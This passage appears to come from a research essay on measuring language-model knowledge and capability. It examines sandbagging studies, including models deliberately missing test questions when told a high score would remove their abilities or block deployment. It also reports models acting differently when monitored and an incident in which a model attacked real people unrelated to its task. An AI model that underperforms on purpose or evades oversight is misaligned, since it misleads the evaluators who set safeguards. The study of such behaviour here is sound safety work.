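Retraining on other facts is the best way to tell the three apart, provided that the original model and a model that never learned the forget set are retrained in the same way. The last two measurements can show that knowledge is masked, but they can't rule it out. The number of steps a model needs to relearn the forget set is less useful, because it also depends on how easy the model is to train.

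Retraining a large commercial model to serve as a control is usually too expensive. A developer could get a similar control by inventing two matched sets of facts before training, including only one set in the training data, and later making the model unlearn that set. The model's answers about the other set would show how often it guesses right about facts it never learned.

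## Deliberate underperformance on tests

A model can do badly on a test while it still has the information, and a tester who sees only the score may not notice. Researchers call this sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines underperformance as doing meaningfully worse on a test than the model could, and calls it strategic when the developer or the model itself causes it deliberately. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low could lead to a release with too few safeguards.

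*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal for safety reasons. On a chemistry test, a model may fail because it never learned chemistry, or because it knows the chemistry but carelessly misreads some questions. A model that refuses does so openly, so the tester can see that its score doesn't measure what it knows. A sandbagging model could have answered correctly but gives wrong answers because a low score serves some purpose.

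Hidden underperformance may not always be deliberate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers might cause it by mistake, for example through shallow unlearning.

### The below-chance test

A student who wants to get every question wrong on a multiple-choice test needs to know something about the answers, because guessing would get some of them right. On 100 questions with four options each, the number of right answers from guessing has

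$$\text{mean} = 100 \times 0.25 = 25, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$$

A score of 5 is 4.6 standard deviations below the mean. A guesser would score 5 or less about once in 8.5 million tests, so a model with that score almost certainly has information about the answers. A guesser would score 14 or less about once in 180 tests.

| How the model answers 100 four-option questions | Expected number right |
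|---|---|
| Knows all the answers and gives them | 100 |
| Knows all the answers but carelessly answers 40 questions at random | 70 |
| Knows 20 answers and guesses the rest | 40 |
| Knows all the answers and chooses to miss 60 | 40 |
| Guesses every time | 25 |
| Knows 80 answers, avoids them and guesses the rest | 5 |

Carelessness alone doesn't push the expected score below 25, because random slips have no connection to which option is right.

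A score of 5 doesn't prove that the model knew 80 of the answers, though, because it only has to recognize one wrong option to get a question wrong. A model that could spot and choose one absurd option in every question would score zero without knowing which of the other three was right. With only two options, recognizing the wrong one also identifies the right one.

A habit of choosing one letter can also produce a score slightly below 25%, if that letter is right less often than the others. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, work out how low such a habit can go. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the share of questions whose right answer is option *c*, and *q<sub>c</sub>* the share of the time that the model picks *c* regardless of the question. The expected accuracy is

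$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c$$

This is an average of the *p<sub>c</sub>*, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. On Gan and colleagues' reasoning questions, the smallest was 23.7%, for option D. When they told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score at a small fraction of their normal level, each model got 3 of 250 questions right (1.2%).

A misinformed model could also score below chance through honest error, by picking the wrong options on questions written to catch popular misconceptions. That can't explain these two results, because the same models got about 97% of the questions right without the instruction. Gan and colleagues add that a below-chance score proves that a model avoided the right answers, but not that it intended to.

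A score this low is awkward for the simplest version of the view that knowledge is the probability of the right answer. The usual correction for guessing turns a score of 5% into −0.27, which would mean that the model knows less than a guesser, even though it has much more information.

### Tests for malingering in people

Psychologists developed this test for people who may be faking or exaggerating symptoms (malingering). Suppose someone who claims to have lost his memory looks at fifty pictures. He then sees each one again beside a new picture and has to pick the old one. If he remembers none of the pictures, he should get about 25 right by guessing. If he gets only 12 right, he has probably remembered many of the pictures and avoided them, because a guesser would score that low only about once in 6,500 tests.

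The test rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses most fakers. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that even malingerers seldom score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests and use other cut-offs. A cut-off can be well above chance if people with genuine memory problems nearly always score above it. Some questionnaires also include scales that check whether a person's answers are worth interpreting, and *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes similar checks for language models.

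Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small open models, using 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When told to pick the option least likely to be right, two of the models scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. These two had enough information to avoid the right answers, but they mostly ignored the instruction to underperform.

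The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction, but mainly by favoring options in the middle of the list. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) checked this by moving the options to new positions, and the model still chose E about half the time. While following the instruction, it got 72.1% of the questions right when the right answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. Its overall score when answering honestly was 38%. A tester who used only questions whose right answer was A would have seen a score below chance and wrongly concluded that the model was avoiding what it knew.

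Sandbagging presupposes knowledge in a limited sense, because the model must by definition be able to do better. But it may get questions wrong while making little use of its information about them, and then its wrong answers are poor evidence of what it knows.

### Why a chosen score defeats the test

The table of expected scores includes two models that get 40 right. One knows 20 answers and guesses the rest, while the other knows all 100 and misses 60 on purpose. The below-chance test can't distinguish them, because neither score is below 25. A below-chance score can be proof of knowledge, but a model can also hide what it knows without scoring below chance.

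The test would have missed some of the underperformance that Gan and colleagues observed. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to lower its score less drastically, it scored 22.4%, which is too close to 23.7% to rule out guessing. Under a different instruction, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.8% to 32%. Both models could answer nearly all of the questions.

The pattern of a model's mistakes can still provide information that its total score doesn't. Gan and colleagues trained a small model to score about as low as a weaker model from a related family. On the hardest third of the questions, the weaker model got 15% right and the trained model got 41%. On the easiest third, the trained model did slightly worse than the weaker one. A model that lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to miss easy questions while getting so many hard ones right.

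When pushed to score lower, the trained model chose D for most questions. At one setting its accuracy was 52.6%, and subtracting a fixed correction from the logits raised it to 73.2%, recovering over half of the accuracy lost in training. As with the model that always answered YES, much of the information about the correct answers was present in the output probabilities but masked by a bias toward one answer.

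Taylor and colleagues tested how well investigators could identify sandbagging when somebody was trying to fool them. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It examined the models' answers, varied the prompts and used probes, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

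Yet training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. As with Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, an improvement shows that a model could do better than its score, but not why it hadn't.

### Instructions, noise and a stated penalty

In an early study, Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), the models gave more wrong answers than under a control instruction, but readily gave the right ones when told to answer correctly. This is good evidence that the models knew the right answers, because their weights were the same in both conditions. The study also shows that a model can do badly on one subject while keeping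 its general performance, which requires it to recognize the subject.

Tice and colleagues looked for a way to recover hidden performance without knowing the right instruction. They added increasingly large random numbers to a model's weights and tested the model at each noise level. They expected the noise to make an ordinary model worse, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the underperformance before it damaged the ability. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it.

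Ordinary models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.29. The largest ratios overstate how much knowledge the noise recovered. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model with a ratio of 10.29 must have started below 10%. If the noise only stopped it from avoiding the right answers on four-option questions, it would be guessing, and its score would rise to about 25%. That is more than two and a half times its starting score, even though it recalled no answers.

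Tice and colleagues' most interesting case used math problems without answer options, so guessing is not a problem. Mistral Large received a prompt that encouraged it to do its best, followed by a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. It solved 20 of 30 problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. Tice and colleagues tried hundreds of noisy versions, but if the noise had left the chance of solving each problem at two-thirds, a given version would have solved all 30 only about once in 190,000 tries.

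Later evidence on noise is limited. Gan and colleagues added noise to an ordinary small model. Its accuracy changed by less than a point before collapsing, which fits the pattern for models that aren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried fuzzing, a related technique, after their contest had ended. It showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the investigators win.

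In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a stated penalty for doing well. In the penalty condition, they added a note to each question telling the model that it was part of a test for dangerous abilities and that a high score would lead to the removal of those abilities. They counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong, the model had answered the same question correctly without the note, and another model judged from the written reasoning that the mistake was deliberate.

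By this strict count, Kimi deliberately missed 43% of the questions with the note and none without it. The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that made the penalty more believable. Its deliberate misses rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it, so it could still produce right answers after the fine-tuning.

Kimi's written reasoning suggests that the change was in how it treated the penalty rather than in its ability to answer. Before the fine-tuning, Kimi deliberately missed about 95% of the questions when its reasoning accepted the note as genuine, but only about 6% when its reasoning doubted the note.

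### Following an instruction to fail

Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies such as van der Weij's are weak evidence that models underperform strategically. A model that gives wrong answers when told to may just be following instructions, as developers train models to do. They compare such a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which is little evidence of what the actor wants. They say researchers need to separate what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do without being told (its propensity).

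The objection also applies to the penalty study, because Kimi's system prompt told it to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous abilities. Haroen and colleagues don't present this as natural behavior. They searched 13 open models for any that would hide their aims from testers without such a prompt, and found none that did so reliably.

Mistral Large's result is a better reply, since its instructions encouraged it to do well. In the control condition, the note threatened to block the model's deployment if it did *badly*, so the threat alone doesn't explain the lower score. In some of its written reasoning, the model also gave the note as its reason for answering wrongly. But the researchers wrote the note and made sure the model opened the file containing it, so Summerfield and colleagues could still say that the model was following a hint. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately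 underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute had found models that could underperform when prompted, but no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

The objection matters much less to whether the model knows the answers. An actor who deliberately gives a wrong answer on stage may know the right one, whoever wrote the script. Similarly, if a model gets 97% of a set of questions right under one instruction and 1% under another, it has information about the answers, whether or not it has any aims of its own.

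### Models that consider that they are being tested

A model could respond to a test as a test only if something in the prompt made it treat the situation as one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

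The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model underperformed. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from ordinary conversations, since a model that raised the possibility of being tested just as often in ordinary conversations would get the same figure.

There is some evidence that models can tell tests from other interactions. Summerfield and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models read transcripts and identified those that came from tests at a rate better than chance. They object that a model can recognize a test in a transcript without being aware when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can recognize indoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

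What a model writes about being tested can also be a poor guide to what drives its behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The model gave this information when asked but didn't act on it, much as Elga and Rayo's Jack can identify his neighbor in one situation but not in another.

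### Whether a motive is a mask

A language model that deliberately fails a test can use its knowledge to do so. Suppose a captured soldier knows that an attack will come by sea, and tells her captors that it will come by land. Her loyalty stops her from giving the right answer, but she says "land" because she knows the answer is "sea". Her motive therefore doesn't mask her knowledge in the way that foam packing masks a glass's fragility, which has no effect while the foam keeps the glass from breaking.

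Whether her motive counts as a mask depends on which disposition we mean. Her loyalty masks a disposition to give the right answer whenever someone asks. But if we mean a disposition to act on the fact in whatever way suits her aims, her lie is an example of it. Dispositionalists define belief in this second way, by what someone would do given her desires, so for them the lie is evidence that she believes the attack will come by sea. Michael Fara's account of ability gives a similar result, because it concerns what people do when they try, and she wasn't trying to answer correctly.

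The source of a language model's motive for failing also matters. A motive that comes from an instruction or a note in the prompt is outside the weights, like a system prompt that blocks an answer. If training had put the motive into the weights, Handfield and Bird would probably deny that the model was disposed to answer correctly on tests. They could still accept that it was disposed to do so in ordinary use, where it had no reason to fail.

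The comparison with foam fits some cases of underperformance better than others. When Llama-3-8B chose E regardless of its content, the model's information about the question had little effect on the answer, and the instruction was much like a mask. When Claude Opus 5 missed 247 questions out of 250, its information about the answers helped produce the mistakes. Moving the right answer to a different position helps distinguish the two cases. A model that is avoiding the right answer will change its choice when that answer moves, while one that favors a particular letter will mostly keep choosing it.

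## What a claim that a model can or cannot do something says

Developers and regulators more often need to know what a model can do than which facts it has. Knowing that Elizabeth I died in 1603 means having one piece of true information, while being able to multiply means succeeding at an unlimited range of problems, including ones nobody has written down. According to Gilbert Ryle, knowing how to do something is just having the ability to do it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, points out that Ryle's view is unclear until we say what kind of ability it means. An excellent swimmer tied to a chair can still swim in one sense, but he can't save a child drowning in front of him.

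Some of the four accounts of knowledge apply to abilities more easily than others. A multiplication problem has a most likely answer, but almost every sample of a long computer program is different. We would have to sort the samples into programs that work and programs that don't, and then "the most likely outcome is success" just means a success rate above one half. The account based on the whole distribution applies easily, as a success rate. Guessing matters less than it does for facts, because random text is almost never a working program.

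Hidden states are harder to use for testing an ability than for testing knowledge of a fact. A probe can test for a stored date, but a model has no stored answer to a problem it has never seen, so a probe can at most test for the intermediate results that a sound method would need. Of the methods for testing knowledge, elicitation applies best to abilities, although practice problems may teach the model a skill it didn't already have.

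### Succeeding if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the old idea that a person can do whatever she would succeed at if she tried. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else, including the prompt and the decoding rule, as background conditions.

Harding and Sharadin reject simpler definitions for three reasons. One success doesn't show that a model can do a task, because a program that picks every token at random has some chance of producing any text. A single failure doesn't rule the ability out, because a different prompt might have worked. Reliable success can also be a coincidence. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding anything. They also cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early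 language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

By their own definition, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across many examples of the task when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. For convenience, they say the model is "trying" when its output is best explained this way, which doesn't require a will or consciousness.

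To make trying testable, they propose changing the input and checking the output in two ways:

1. The output should change when the change to the input matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
2. The output should stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus".

A model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the first check. If the prompt asks instead for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may give 57 by luck, but it will fail the second check because it will often give another number when the sum is reworded.

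An evaluator runs many examples of the task under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate for the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

This definition separates two ways a prompt can help. Demonstrations may get a model to attempt the task, while an instruction to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Model 4's "I do not know" isn't an attempt to answer, so the definition doesn't count it as a failure. Training a model to refuse mainly reduces how often it tries. Harding and Sharadin treat an output filter as a mask that leaves the model's general ability in place.

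### Problems with the test for trying

Random sampling complicates the second check because Model 1's answer may change from R to W1 even when the input stays the same. The evaluator therefore has to compare how often each answer appears before and after a rewording. The first check also needs care, because a change that matters to the task can leave the right answer the same. For example, changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 leaves it at 57.

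A model that works out the sum and deliberately adds one poses a more serious problem. It answers 23 + 34 with 58 and 24 + 34 with 59, and rewording the question doesn't change its answers. It passes both checks, so under the test, its sandbagging counts as a failed attempt to add. Harding and Sharadin allow for other evidence about what best explains an output, including evidence from inside the model, but an evaluator who uses only the two checks would underestimate this model.

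Discarding outputs can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, fails 10 in ways that look like attempts, and writes nonsense for the other 30. It solves 60% of all the problems but 86% of the ones it attempts. If it wrote nonsense because those problems were too hard, the 86% overstates its ability. Harding and Sharadin recommend deciding in advance what counts as trying, and being cautious when a model attempts only a narrow range of problems. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second check can't be used.

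### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from dispositions instead of trying. A capability, on their account, is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity is a disposition that varies with incentives, such as whether the model has signs that someone is monitoring it. They write both as

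$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where *v* is the behavior of interest, such as a correct answer, π stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the system. To measure a disposition, a researcher keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of *v* changes. The result is a curve, like a record of how often a type of glass breaks at each level of force.

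A benchmark average does not show this curve. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems at each length from one to eight steps, and two models take it. One solves every problem of up to five steps and none of the longer ones. The other solves 62.5% of the problems at every length. Both score 62.5%, but only the second is likely to solve any ten-step problems.

Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea is "62.5%" hot. That number would generally rise with the real temperature, but it would also depend on which indicators were available. They also complain that scores often don't separate the effects of the model from those of its system prompt and filters, and that benchmarks need questions whose answers people can check. They cite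 a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

More sophisticated statistics don't automatically solve the problem. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, a simple model gives the probability that a system of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* as

$$\frac{\exp(\theta - b)}{1 + \exp(\theta - b)}$$

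Researchers usually estimate *b* from how many systems failed the problem. The estimate then depends on which systems they included and doesn't show why the problem was hard. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to measure difficulty independently, for example by counting steps.

One objection to red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that produce harmful behavior, is that it covers only a small set of situations chosen by the testers. A striking failure may be typical of the model, or it may occur only under contrived prompts. This is a fair objection to using red teaming to measure a propensity. It matters less when testing a claim that a model can't do something, because a single example may refute the claim.

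They illustrate their method with arithmetic and honesty. For arithmetic, a researcher would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, then find, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. For honesty under pressure, the researcher would vary how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent the user's need seems and whether there are signs of oversight, and record whether the model gives disallowed advice. But a model could refuse dishonestly or give the advice honestly, so the second example measures compliance with rules more than honesty.

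Demands are also not always easy to separate from incentives. A longer task is harder, but it may also increase a model's incentive to take shortcuts. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be other useful ways to classify the features of a situation.

### A model that could do a task but never does

Suppose developers train a model so that it never attempts to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would then have no attempts to score. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

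Philosophers know this problem from an example by Keith Lehrer. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and can't try to take a piece. He seems unable to take the candy, but the simple analysis implies that he can, because he would get a piece if he tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest they could also require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model, measured by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it.

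Kittle argues that such additions make analyses based on trying circular. On the usual view, trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Whether Larry can try is therefore itself a question about what he can do. Harding and Sharadin may avoid this circularity, because the probability of an output isn't itself an ability. But their addition creates a different problem, because whether a model has a capability would then depend partly on how likely the model is to use it.

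Voudouris and colleagues argue instead that a system may be internally capable of working out how to make a harmful chemical even if no ethically acceptable test would reveal it. They propose measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This works only if researchers know which features the two kinds of task share. It can also miss sudden changes, as with the invented model that solves every problem of up to five steps but fails at six.

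Their account needs something like trying as well. If the incentives are such that a model always refuses, its success rate is zero at every level of difficulty, and the curve makes it look incapable. To see its capability, a researcher has to find incentives under which it makes attempts. When only attempts can succeed, the two accounts fit together in a simple formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

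A model that attempts a task 1% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts has the same overall success rate, 0.9%, as a model that attempts the task 90% of the time and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Someone who stole the weights and trained away the refusals would gain far more from the first model.

If a model never makes an attempt, an evaluator can estimate the second factor only by extrapolating or by changing the model. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept that success after a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original had the ability. For a safety decision, it is more informative to report that the original model made no attempts and how the fine-tuned one performed than to report only that the model "can" or "cannot" do the task.

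### What failures can establish

As with knowledge on the elicitation view, one suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a model can do a task, so saying that it can't means ruling out all of them. With *E* for those conditions and *t* for the required success rate, "the model cannot do X" means that

$$P(\text{success} \mid e) \le t \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

One success refutes the claim that a model never does X, if it wasn't a coincidence and the prompt didn't supply the solution, but it doesn't show that the model can do X reliably. For dangerous tasks, the threshold *t* may have to be very low, since an attacker who can check each result may need only one success in a thousand attempts.

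Failures are weaker evidence. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that *n* independent draws all fail, equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate *p* that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Draws, all failures | Highest success rate left open |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a model's true success rate were above 0.3%, it would fail 1,000 attempts in a row less than 5% of the time. But 1,000 failures don't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would still produce about 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

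The limit applies only to the prompt, decoding rule and tools in the test. A thousand runs under greedy decoding are effectively one run. If a tool was broken, the failures mostly reflect that fault. If the model refused 900 times out of a thousand, it made only 100 attempts, so its success rate when it tries could be as high as 3%.

Changing the prompt requires a separate calculation. Suppose a researcher chooses 50 prompts at random from a large collection, tests each thoroughly, and finds that none works. At 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of the prompts in the collection could still work. An attacker would also keep looking for the best prompt instead of choosing at random. Further training and better tools add more conditions, which no number of samples from the original model can cover.

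### The wording of system cards and the EU code

AI developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" in the company's safety policy, and that it is not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. The card also describes the model's abilities in this area as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. If the tests underestimated both models equally, this comparison could still be right, but the conclusion about the threshold might be wrong.

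The wording for Claude Fable 5.1 is more cautious in that it presents the conclusion as a judgment. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that this model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Readers still need the test details to know which prompts, tools and numbers of attempts that judgment relies on.

Whether a claim about ability is true also depends on which system it describes. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and says that Fable 5 has safeguards that "block its ability" to do tasks in high-risk areas. The claim that Fable 5 cannot do such a task could therefore be true of the product even if the model's weights are capable of it.

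OpenAI has used a weaker kind of statement, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This describes the limits of the company's evidence without claiming that a model has or lacks the ability. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI later made a positive but conditional claim that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

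The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has detailed requirements for such tests. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

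Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimize the risk of "under-elicitation" and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the tools and software the model is expected to have in use. This gives *E* a sensible boundary, since the test becomes whether a relevant attacker could get the model to do the task, rather than whether any conceivable prompt would work.

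The chapter also covers common reasons why a model might fail a test of something it can do. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower its scores. The code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) lists large samples and repeated tests under different conditions as ways to show that results are accurate. Developers also have to update their reports if better testing methods seriously undermine their earlier conclusions, so a finding that a model can't do something may have to be revised even if the model doesn't change.

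The code defines its concepts less precisely than its procedures. Its glossary describes elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and propensities so that testers can measure the full range likely to be attainable. This definition covers both revealing an ability and adding one, which is reasonable for estimating risk, since an attacker could do either. The code also lists a lack of reliability as a propensity, whereas Harding and Sharadin make reliable success part of having a capability.

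Actual tests may use few attempts. In a comparison of developers' practices, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "pass@5" results among the reported tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Five failures on one question are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, although failures on many similar questions would be stronger evidence about the group.

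A more exact version of Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 5 would separate the results from the judgment. With an invented test and invented numbers, it might read:

> We gave Claude Opus 5 50 research tasks, chosen at random from those our staff completed last year. It had the same tools as our staff, the best of ten prompts we had compared on other tasks, and 20 independent attempts at each task. We did not fine-tune it on similar work. It attempted every task and completed none. At 95% confidence, it would complete no more than 6% of such tasks under these conditions. We judge from these results that it could not replace our researchers.

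If the model completed a single task, the reported result would change, but the final judgment might not. Someone who doubted that judgment could test it by fine-tuning the model, allowing it more attempts, or choosing tasks that better represent the researchers' work.
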